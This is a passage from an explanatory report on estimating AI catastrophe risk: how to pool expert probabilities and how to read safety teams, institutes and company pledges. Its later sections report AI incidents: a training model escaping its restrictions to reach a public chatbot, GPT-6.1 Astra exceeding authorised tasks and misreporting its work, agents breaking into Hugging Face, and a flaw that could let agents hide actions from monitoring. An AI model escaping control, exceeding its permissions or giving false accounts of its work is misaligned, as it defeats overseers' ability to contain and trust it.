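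Nobody can measure r this way for AI catastrophe, because that requires many similar questions with known answers. Nor can anyone infer it from the respondents' answers, since experts who agree may all be right or may share a mistake, and even those who disagree may all be too high or too low. In the 2023 survey, the 1,321 answers about extinction or disempowerment had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 23 percentage points. The mean's margin of error would be about 1.2 points if the errors were independent, but about 15 points if r were 0.1.

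In the two-world model, correlation reduces how much a group of experts should change an assessor's mind. Suppose one expert's worry has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Ten independent experts with the same worry would have a combined ratio of 1.5^10, or about 58, and would raise the overall risk from 3.5% to 26%. With a correlation of about 0.26, ten experts count as only three. As a rough rule, the combined ratio would then be 1.5^3, or about 3.4, and the risk would rise to 8.5%.

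An assessor should therefore consult different kinds of experts before consulting more of the same kind. Suppose experts' opinions have a correlation of 0.5 within a research community and 0.1 between communities. A hundred experts from one community are then worth about two independent opinions, while ten experts, two from each of five communities, are worth more than four. Sarma and colleagues criticize AI forecasting for relying on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and suggest bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology.

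### How experts come to share mistakes

Many specialists learned to think about AI risk from the same few works, such as Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A flaw that readers tend to miss in one of these works will mislead many of them in the same direction. Professional training can also produce shared errors among people who are not worried. Machine-learning researchers who have seen earlier predictions about AI fail may all be too quick to dismiss new ones, and superforecasters who start from past frequencies will all be wrong if AI does not follow past patterns.

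Experts also hear the same news. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure or a widely discussed theoretical risk. If every expert read about the same incident the week before a survey, their estimates could rise together.

There is some evidence that these influences don't determine what people think. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. This suggests that r is well below 1. But as the table shows, even a correlation of 0.1 makes a very large survey worth only about ten independent opinions.

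In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described another way for errors to spread, called an information cascade. Suppose researchers announce one after another whether they think AI is dangerous. Each has a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer two times out of three, and each hears all the earlier announcements.

1. The first researcher has nothing else to go on and follows their own evidence.
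2. The second researcher's evidence points the same way, so they agree.
3. The third researcher's evidence points the other way. But the first two announcements reveal two pieces of evidence against their one, so they reasonably agree with the others.
4. The fourth researcher learns nothing from the third, who would have made the same announcement whatever their own evidence was. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them.

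A thousand researchers who give their opinions one after another could end up agreeing because of two pieces of evidence. If researchers follow their own evidence whenever it is exactly offset by what they infer from earlier opinions, the group settles on the wrong answer 20% of the time, however large it is. If they had all written down their own evidence before hearing anyone else, the majority would almost never be wrong.

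Cascades can produce complacency as easily as alarm. Because they rest on little evidence, a small amount of new public evidence can overturn them. A sudden change in expert opinion may therefore mean only that the old consensus had weak support.

Researchers hear what prominent colleagues think before they answer surveys. According to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that social influence makes people's estimates converge without making them more accurate. An interviewer can partly avoid this problem by asking experts what they have observed themselves and what they would think if they had never heard anyone else's estimate.

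### Opinions drawn from the same text

Kauk's November 2026 study of 241 language models is close to the extreme case in which every opinion has the same origin. When AI Impacts asked researchers the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, a range more than five times as wide as the models'. The models' mean answer was 10.2%, and treating them as independent experts would give a margin of error of only 0.6 percentage points. If the correlation between their errors were 0.9, all 241 models together would provide only as much information as 1.1 independent opinions.

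Newer models also agree more closely with each other. The standard deviation of the answers was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released on or after that date, but the newer models did not give higher estimates. Kauk suggests that newer models may agree more because they share more training data, including published estimates of the risk. If so, each new survey of experts could make the models agree more without giving them any new evidence about AI.

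Kauk proposes withholding the published estimates from a model's training to test whether its answer changes. Researchers can't do this with people. But an expert who knows that the last survey's median was 5%, and chooses a number near it because it seems respectable, is relying on published estimates much as the models do.

### Three ways to pool probabilities

To combine several experts' probabilities into one number, an assessor has to choose a pooling rule. The most common are the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds. For the geometric mean of odds, the assessor converts each probability p to odds, o = p / (1 − p), multiplies the n odds together and takes the nth root, O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n). The pooled probability is O / (1 + O).

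Suppose five experts put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 13.2% and the median is 5%. The odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1, and the fifth root of their product is 0.036, which corresponds to a probability of 3.5%. The first row of the table gives these results, and the other rows show how they change if one expert becomes more extreme.

| Experts' answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
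|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| The lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| The highest answer rises to 99% | 23.0% | 5% | 8.2% |

**The mean** is right if one of the experts has a good model of the world, the others add nothing, and the assessor has no idea which one it is. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and adds that the mean keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The mean gives every outcome one third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, which adds up to only about 97%. A commenter replied that the assessor could scale the results up to 100%, but then the probability of one outcome would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

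The mean can also give one careless expert too much influence. Another commenter imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket look like an excellent investment. In the five-expert example, the highest answer contributes 10 of the mean's 13.2 percentage points. An assessor who uses the mean should be willing to give that expert a one-in-five chance of being the one who is right.

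**The median** protects against careless or extreme answers at both ends, so it is a sensible choice when many respondents have spent only a minute on the question. But it doesn't depend on how far the other answers are from the middle, so an extreme answer would also have little effect if it came from an insider who has seen something alarming, or from someone who has found a good reason to think the risk is tiny.

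**The geometric mean of odds** gives the same result whether the assessor pools the experts' answers before or after accounting for new evidence, provided the experts agree on how strong that evidence is. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Suppose all five experts learn of an experiment and agree that it doubles the odds of catastrophe. The assessor gets 6.7% in either order. The mean gives 19.3% if the experts update first and 23.4% if the assessor pools first. *Support for geometric pooling* describes a related problem, which is that a weighted mean can't match what a Bayesian would conclude by treating each opinion as evidence, except in trivial cases.

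The geometric mean of odds also has the better record on questions with known answers. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that it beat the mean and the median on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters. It also did slightly better on 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a Brier score of about 0.117, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. These results may not carry over to AI catastrophe, where forecasters get no feedback and some of their answers are close to zero. A single answer of 0% would make the pooled estimate 0%, regardless of the other answers.

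*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows how much an estimate can depend on how opinions are combined. The paper surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk on the probability of each of six steps towards an AI catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. The paper then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying six answers, one picked at random for each step. The geometric mean of the results was about 1.6%, and roughly half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%.

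The pessimistic figure of 18.7% and the optimistic figure of 1.6% come from the same answers. Because the simulation picks the answer to each step separately, the ordinary mean of its results should also be close to 18.7%. About 5% of the simulations gave a risk of 50% or more, and these pull the mean up. If an assessor thinks the truth is equally likely to be any of the simulated results, the chance of catastrophe is their mean. The 1.6% figure describes a typical result and should not be used as the chance of catastrophe, although the simulations do support the author's claim that a low-risk world may be more likely than not.

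No rule is right in every case, so an assessor should apply all three. If the results are close, the choice of rule doesn't matter. If they differ by a factor of four, as in the example, the assessor has to decide whether the extreme answers reflect knowledge or carelessness.

### Extremizing

Every rule so far gives an answer between the lowest and highest expert estimates, but sometimes the right answer lies outside that range. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip, and both flips are heads. Each expert correctly estimates the chance of heads at 2/3. Someone who knows about both flips should estimate it at 3/4, because two heads are stronger evidence than one.

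Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the pooled probability further from the starting point. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1. In the coin example, the pooled odds are 2 to 1 and the right odds are 3 to 1, so d is about 1.6.

The correction helps only to the extent that the experts have different evidence. If both experts had watched the same flip, the right answer would still be 2/3, and extremizing would count the flip twice. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, the less the experts' information overlaps, the more the assessor should extremize. AI specialists who draw on the same experiments and arguments overlap a lot, so their d should be close to 1. Even with varied forecasters, extremizing is not guaranteed to help, according to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014). On the Metaculus questions, extremizing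 the geometric mean with a power of 2.5 made it slightly less accurate by one of the two scores.

For unlikely events, the experts' starting point matters even more than the power. Raising odds to a power pushes the estimate away from 50%, which makes sense if the experts started at 50%. With d = 1.5, the 3.5% from the five-expert example falls to 0.7%. But if the experts all started at 0.1% and the evidence persuaded them to raise their estimates, the assessor should push the estimate up, away from 0.1%, and the same power gives about 18%. Nobody knows what probabilities AI experts would have given before seeing any evidence, and these probably differed between experts. This is a strong reason not to extremize their estimates at all.

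### Cooke's classical model

Giving every expert the same weight seems wasteful if some are much better than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their test results, and risk analysts have used it for volcanoes, ice sheets and food-borne diseases. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes how it works.

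1. **Ask seed questions.** The analyst asks about quantities whose true values the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each, the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth lies below them. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) used the number of new types of ransomware in the past year as one such question.
2. **Score calibration.** The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about 1 true value in the lowest range, 9 in each of the middle two and 1 in the highest. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
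3. **Score information.** Experts get a higher score for narrower ranges, because an expert who thinks a city has between ten and ten million inhabitants is not very helpful.
4. **Calculate weights.** The analyst multiplies the two scores and gives no weight to experts whose calibration is below a cut-off. The final estimate is the weighted mean of the remaining experts' distributions. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives this combined "expert" the best score on the seed questions.

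Calibration can greatly affect the weights. An expert with 3, 7, 7 and 3 true values in the four ranges gets a calibration score of about 0.10, while an overconfident expert with 5 in each range gets about 0.0001. If their information scores are equal and both pass the cut-off, the first expert gets more than 700 times the weight of the second.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out a flaw in the calibration score. An expert who knows every answer may score lower than one who is properly uncertain. If all 20 true values fall in the middle two ranges, 10 in each, the score is only about 0.24, because a well-calibrated expert should occasionally have a true value fall outside those ranges. Critics also object that the weights depend heavily on which seed questions the analyst chooses.

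Correlation between seed questions is a problem here too. If one unexpected event affects the answers to many seed questions, a good expert can fail them all at once. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. He estimates that in three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), the method probably needs more than ten questions to work well.

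Finding good seed questions is easy when the past resembles the future. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) tested experts on past changes in food prices before asking them about future ones. For AI catastrophe, an analyst could ask how often a new model deceives its testers, how many serious AI incidents governments recorded last year, or how long a company took to fix a known weakness. An expert could answer all of these well and still not know whether people could regain control of an AI system that had escaped. The questions would also have to cover many subjects, since the answers to a dozen questions about benchmark scores might all depend on one unexpectedly good model.

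Analysts could still use Cooke's model to weight experts on how fast AI will improve or how common cyberattacks will be, where they can find similar questions with known answers to use as seed questions. For the chance that humanity permanently loses control, the weights would be more precise than the seed questions can justify.

### Treating experts' numbers as data

A statistician can also treat each expert's number as a measurement from an imperfect instrument, instead of a candidate for the right answer. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) models experts' biases, random errors and the correlation between them, then works out what the truth is likely to be given their answers. In the simplest version:

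expert's answer = best estimate from the evidence + shared error + individual error

The answers are usually expressed in log odds, so an error multiplies or divides the odds by some factor. The spread of the answers shows how large the individual errors are. The shared error doesn't affect the spread, so the statistician has to assume a plausible size for it.

Assuming no shared error, the 95% interval for the five experts above is roughly 0.4% to 26%. If 1,000 experts had the same average and spread, the interval would shrink to between 3% and 4%. But if a typical shared error multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7, the interval for 1,000 experts becomes 0.5% to 20%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the assumed shared error, so surveying another 100,000 people would hardly reduce it.

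With this approach, the assessor must state assumptions that simple pooling rules leave implicit. An assessor who thinks safety specialists' odds are twice the true odds because of selection effects can halve them before combining them with other groups' estimates, and can raise capability researchers' odds if they seem to underestimate the risk. Readers can then dispute these adjustments separately from the rest of the calculation.

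Analysts can also start from the experts' combined estimate and update it as results arrive from tests of new AI systems, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends. They have to make sure the experts had not already taken those results into account. The method is far from mature. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that the field has no consensus on the state of the art. For catastrophic risks, people disagree about both the numbers and which steps the model should include.

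### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

All these methods produce a probability or a range of probabilities. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides the difference between randomness and ignorance. He imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank.

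- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Only one side definitely has a star, so belief in a star is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome. Two sides definitely have no star, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- **Probability** could reasonably be 1/3, the share of stars among the sides the person has seen.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents ignorance about the three unseen sides. Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. An expert who says 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], which includes no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which is almost all ignorance. The first expert thinks they understand the danger well, while the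 second thinks hardly anyone knows anything about it.

Lohn applies this to the 2023 study in which sceptics and concerned experts disagreed by a factor of about 250. Both groups could mathematically have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differed only in how much evidence they saw against it. For example, the sceptics' numbers could have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Nobody asked either group for these numbers, so this is only a possibility, and Lohn thinks the groups' reasons suggest that their beliefs differed too. But if it were true, the groups should have spent their time discussing the reasons to expect safety, because they already agreed on the strength of the case for catastrophe.

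Independence also matters when combining these numbers. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are undecided about the remaining 85% and 80% and their evidence is independent, their combined belief is 32%, because both provide evidence for catastrophe and neither provides evidence against it. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to safety, a method called Dempster's rule gives only 4.2%. Another method, Yager's rule, treats their disagreement as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a form of geometric averaging that keeps the result between the two experts' numbers.

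Like ordinary extremizing, the calculation that gives 4.2% implicitly starts from 50%, so estimates of 15% and 20% both count as evidence against catastrophe. If two independent experts had instead started at 1% and their evidence had raised them to 15% and 20%, Bayes' rule would give a combined probability of about 81%. An assessor who uses Dempster's rule without noticing this assumption could conclude that the risk is low even though both experts' evidence had raised their estimates.

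Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts may be worse at stating belief and plausibility than probabilities because they have had less practice. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Even without his formulas, the answers show whether a low probability reflects good evidence of safety or a lack of evidence either way.

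An interval is often more useful than a single probability when the whole interval leads to the same decision. Suppose an assessor's interval for the risk is 0.5% to 20%. A rule that is worth its cost at any risk above 0.2% is then worth adopting, whether 3.5% or 13.2% is the better estimate. If the rule is worth its cost only above 5%, the interval shows that the decision depends on things nobody knows yet. A government might then fund research to narrow the interval, or choose a cheaper, reversible rule.

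If the government can't wait for research before deciding, it needs a single probability to compare the expected costs, and the mean is usually the best choice. It should still publish the interval and explain how much of its width comes from disagreement between experts and how much from the possibility that they are all wrong in the same way. For example, the middle 90% of the language models' answers runs from 3.5% to 15.8%. This range measures how much the models disagree, not any error they share, so the true risk could easily lie outside it.

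## Interpreting safety teams, institutes and research programmes

Companies have many reasons to set up safety teams, and most of those reasons would apply even if AI were harmless. Institutional activity can still look like firmer evidence of danger than expert opinion, because a company that sets up a safety team has to pay salaries and give up computing power, whereas an expert can answer a survey in a minute or two.

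### Reasons that apply in a safe world

An assessor can estimate the likelihood ratio of an institution in four steps:

1. List the reasons the institution might exist even if the risk were low.
2. Estimate how likely each reason would be to produce it.
3. Estimate how likely the organisation's leaders would be to create it because they feared a catastrophe, both in the high-risk world and in the low-risk world.
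4. Work out how likely the institution is in each world, and take the ratio.

For a safety team at an AI company, the first two steps might give the following. The percentages are guesses.

| Reason | How it leads to a safety team | Chance that it is enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Some researchers won't join a company that ignores safety | 30% |
| Liability | After an accident, a court may ask whether the company took reasonable care | 20% |
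| Regulation | The company wants to comply with rules or avoid stricter ones | 20% |
| Reputation | Customers and investors prefer a company that looks responsible | 40% |
| Available grants | Somebody else will pay for the research | 10% |

If these reasons work independently, the chance that none of them is enough is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 24%. For the third step, suppose fear of a catastrophe would lead to a team with 80% probability in the high-risk world and 20% in the low-risk world. The second figure isn't zero because leaders can fear something that isn't dangerous.

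The company then has no team only if neither the ordinary reasons nor fear leads it to create one. The chance of that is about 5% in the high-risk world (24% × 20%) and about 19% in the low-risk world (24% × 80%). A team therefore has a 95% chance of existing in the high-risk world and an 81% chance in the low-risk world, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. In the two-world model, learning that the team exists raises the estimate of overall risk from 3.5% to 4.0%.

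If fear were the only reason for a team, the ratio would be 80% over 20%, or 4, and the estimated risk would rise to 9.6%. So the ordinary reasons remove most of the signal's strength. This result doesn't depend much on the exact guesses. If reputation played no part, for instance, the ratio would still be only about 1.4.

A company in a dangerous world might still have no safety team, because its leaders might not understand the danger or might fear that competitors will overtake them. Either possibility makes a safety team less likely in a dangerous world, so the existence of a team is even weaker evidence of danger.

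Counting institutions can exaggerate the evidence in the same way as counting experts. Anthropic published the first company framework for managing catastrophic AI risks in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have since adopted similar ones. These 12 frameworks are far from independent signals. Anthropic (2026) explains that it had hoped other companies would copy its policy, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. A framework written because the law requires it is almost no evidence about the danger. Treating all 12 as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would give a combined ratio of about 9 and raise the overall risk to 15%.

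### Evidence of danger and protection against it

A town with a large fire station probably has a history of fires, but the station's crews also put fires out. Similarly, AI safety work is evidence that the hazard is real, which should raise an estimate of the risk, but it may also reduce the hazard, which should lower the estimate.

The two-world model keeps the effects apart. Learning that a safety team exists raises credence in the high-risk world from 10% to 11.8%, and if the team achieves nothing, the overall risk is 4.0%. Now suppose the team's work lowers the chance of catastrophe in the high-risk world from 30% to 24%:

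0.118 × 24% + 0.882 × 0.5% = 3.3%

This is below the starting point of 3.5%, even though the assessor is now more confident that the technology is dangerous. The two effects cancel out if the work lowers the 30% to about 25.6%, so the existence of a team with a ratio of 1.2 lowers the overall estimate only if its work removes more than about a seventh of the danger.

People who argue about safety teams often consider only what a team's existence suggests about the risk, or only how its work might reduce that risk. For example, someone might argue that OpenAI wouldn't employ safety researchers unless AI were dangerous, without considering what the researchers achieve, or that there is no need to worry because OpenAI has safety researchers, without considering why it might need them.

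An assessor also has to check what the 30% already includes. If it is the risk after companies have done the usual amount of safety work, an ordinary safety team shouldn't lower it further. Unusually good work should lower it, and news that a company does less than expected should raise it. Safety work can also increase the danger, for example if it makes a model reliable enough to sell and this speeds up the development of more powerful models. If it raised the 30% to 33%, the overall risk would be 4.3%.

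### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an action can reveal something that words can't. Employers can't see how capable job applicants are, and every applicant will claim to be capable. Suppose a degree increases a person's lifetime earnings by $100,000, and the effort of getting it costs a capable student the equivalent of $60,000 and a less capable student $140,000. Only capable students will get degrees, so employers can infer that an applicant with a degree is capable, even if the applicant learned nothing useful at university.

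An action is evidence of a hidden quality only if it is worth taking for people who have the quality and not for people who don't. High cost alone doesn't ensure this. If the degree cost everyone $60,000, everyone would get one, so having one wouldn't show who has the quality.

With AI companies, the hidden quality is a belief that the technology is dangerous. Suppose that delaying a model for three months would cost $500 million, and that a disaster would cost the company $100 billion. A company that thinks the delay would prevent a 1% chance of disaster expects to save $1 billion, so it delays, while one that thinks the chance is 0.01% expects to save only $10 million, so it releases the model. Outsiders can therefore infer from a delay that the company is worried. But if the delay also earned $600 million in goodwill from regulators and customers, both companies would delay, and outsiders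 couldn't tell which one was worried.

Suppose fear would lead a company to take an expensive action with 40% probability in the high-risk world and 10% in the low-risk world, while ordinary reasons would lead to it only 5% of the time in either world. The action then has a 43% chance in the high-risk world (1 − 0.95 × 0.6) and a 14.5% chance in the low-risk world (1 − 0.95 × 0.9). It is about three times as likely in the high-risk world, so seeing it raises the overall risk from 3.5% to 7.9%.

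No matter how much a company sacrifices by taking an action, the action can prove only that its leaders are worried, not that they are right. If leaders would be worried 80% of the time in the high-risk world and 20% of the time in the low-risk world, even perfect proof of their worry would favour the high-risk world by a likelihood ratio of only 4.

Four features of a safety programme help to show whether an organisation is paying a price that ordinary reasons wouldn't justify.

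| Feature | Easy to explain by ordinary reasons | Harder to explain without fear of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of budget and computing power | The company promises resources or employs a small team | The company delivers a large share and lets outsiders check |
| Authority to stop a release | Executives ask the safety team for advice | The safety team can block a release that executives want |
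| Losses accepted | The company delays a product that doesn't work well | The company gives up a product that works well and would sell |
| Conduct after bad findings | The company repairs the fault and continues | The company publishes the fault and waits until independent testers confirm the repair |

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI warned that such systems could cause human extinction, gave the team four years to solve the problem, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. The announcement also invited machine-learning researchers to apply for jobs, so recruitment was one of its purposes.

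OpenAI's promise of computing power for its safety team looked like credible evidence that it took the risk seriously, because it needs the same chips to build and run its products. But OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

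OpenAI may never have believed its own warning, but there are other explanations. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never defined the promise. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem as a whole and expected many teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team was not necessarily going to get all of it.

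Office politics may have mattered too. Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips got worse after that, although another said it had existed from the beginning. OpenAI's leaders also wanted to put more effort into testing the models the company was developing at the time. The Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2024) described the team's end as a merger into OpenAI's broader research.

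None of these explanations depends on whether superintelligent AI would be dangerous, so the dissolution is weak evidence either way. Suppose it was 0.9 times as likely in the high-risk world as in the low-risk world, and that losing the team's work raised the chance of catastrophe in the high-risk world from 30% to 33%. The two effects would cancel out and leave the overall risk at 3.5%.

The promise deserved caution from the start. An outsider who gave it a ratio of 3 in 2023 would have had to return from 7.9% to about 4.0% on learning that OpenAI hadn't delivered the chips. The promised share was also smaller than it seemed, because it covered only computing power secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, full delivery would have taken only 2% of the new total.

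### Government institutes and their new names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, during the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding, less than a hundredth of 1% of annual British government spending. A government could easily spend that much on a technology that posed no threat to humanity. ChatGPT had just made AI famous, ministers wanted to influence international rules, and officials needed technical expertise to deal with fraud and cyberattacks.

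In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some people took the removal of "safety" from both names as a sign that governments no longer believed in the danger.

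Politics better explains the new names. An American administration that disliked regulation had taken office in January 2025, and the British government wanted economic growth and good relations with Washington. Neither government justified the change with evidence that advanced AI had become safer. Both could have made it whether or not the risk of an AI catastrophe was high, so the likelihood ratio for the new names is close to 1.

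The institutes' activities are more informative than the names governments give them. In September 2026 the British institute was still testing for dangerous behaviour. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. Cutting the institute's staff or ending such tests would have mattered more than renaming it, mainly because that would have weakened a defence. Neither institute began with the power to stop a company from releasing a model, so by that measure both were weak signals even under their original names.

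### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, based the safeguards each model needed on what the model could do. A model that could help people make biological weapons, for example, would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic said it would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment.

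Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risk seriously. But a company that pledges to pause gives up little until it has to keep the pledge. The second version of the policy already let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, though he accepts that people could easily get the impression that it had bound itself.

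Anthropic mainly attributes the change to competition. It argues that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be no safer. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it didn't make sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

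Anthropic gives other reasons too. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove the risk was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped, and some of the safeguards it might eventually need were impossible for a single company to implement. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

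A company that feared a catastrophe might still continue development if its competitors did, because stopping would be pointless if another company then built the same system with fewer precautions. But this argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its products. Both a worried company and an unworried one could have made this change for the reason Anthropic gave, so the change has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of danger.

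The change does matter for how well Anthropic would respond to danger. If removing the pledge raised the chance of catastrophe in the high-risk world from 30% to 31%, the overall risk would rise from 3.45% to 3.55%. Anthropic partly made up for the loss by promising to publish an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months, which could alert others to a danger even if Anthropic carried on. It also kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. This would be a better signal than the old pledge because the company would have to pay for it every year, not only in an emergency.

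### A paused training run and a shelved model

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training, which should have had no internet access, got past its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused other training and testing of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, it blocked internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found.

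The pause was a loss for OpenAI because stopping a training run delays future products. But it was short, and OpenAI spent it on repairs it would probably have needed anyway. OpenAI also had a reason to be careful even if AI could never threaten humanity, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and another break-in could have led to lawsuits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents of lost control.

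In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had gone beyond its authorised tasks and had sometimes given false accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, and major developers rarely shelve a model for safety reasons.

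OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger signal than the training pause because the company gave up a planned product just before its annual developer conference. But the model was also a bad product, since businesses don't want an assistant that ignores the limits of a task and misreports its work. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue the newer model would have earned. Altman had also just supported calls for slower AI development, and releasing the model would have embarrassed him.

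A likelihood ratio of about 1.5 seems reasonable for the decision and would raise the overall risk from 3.5% to 4.7%. An assessor who has already taken the test results into account should use a lower ratio, because OpenAI's reaction mostly shows that it took those results seriously.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) leaves some doubt about who can stop a release. It explains that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use inside the company, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show whether these reviewers could overrule executives determined to release a model, because the executives may have agreed with them.

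OpenAI's handling of bad findings is also only partly reassuring. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

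### Dismissals and outside assessors

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. OpenAI and the researchers confirm the dismissals but disagree about the reason. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, while Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests.

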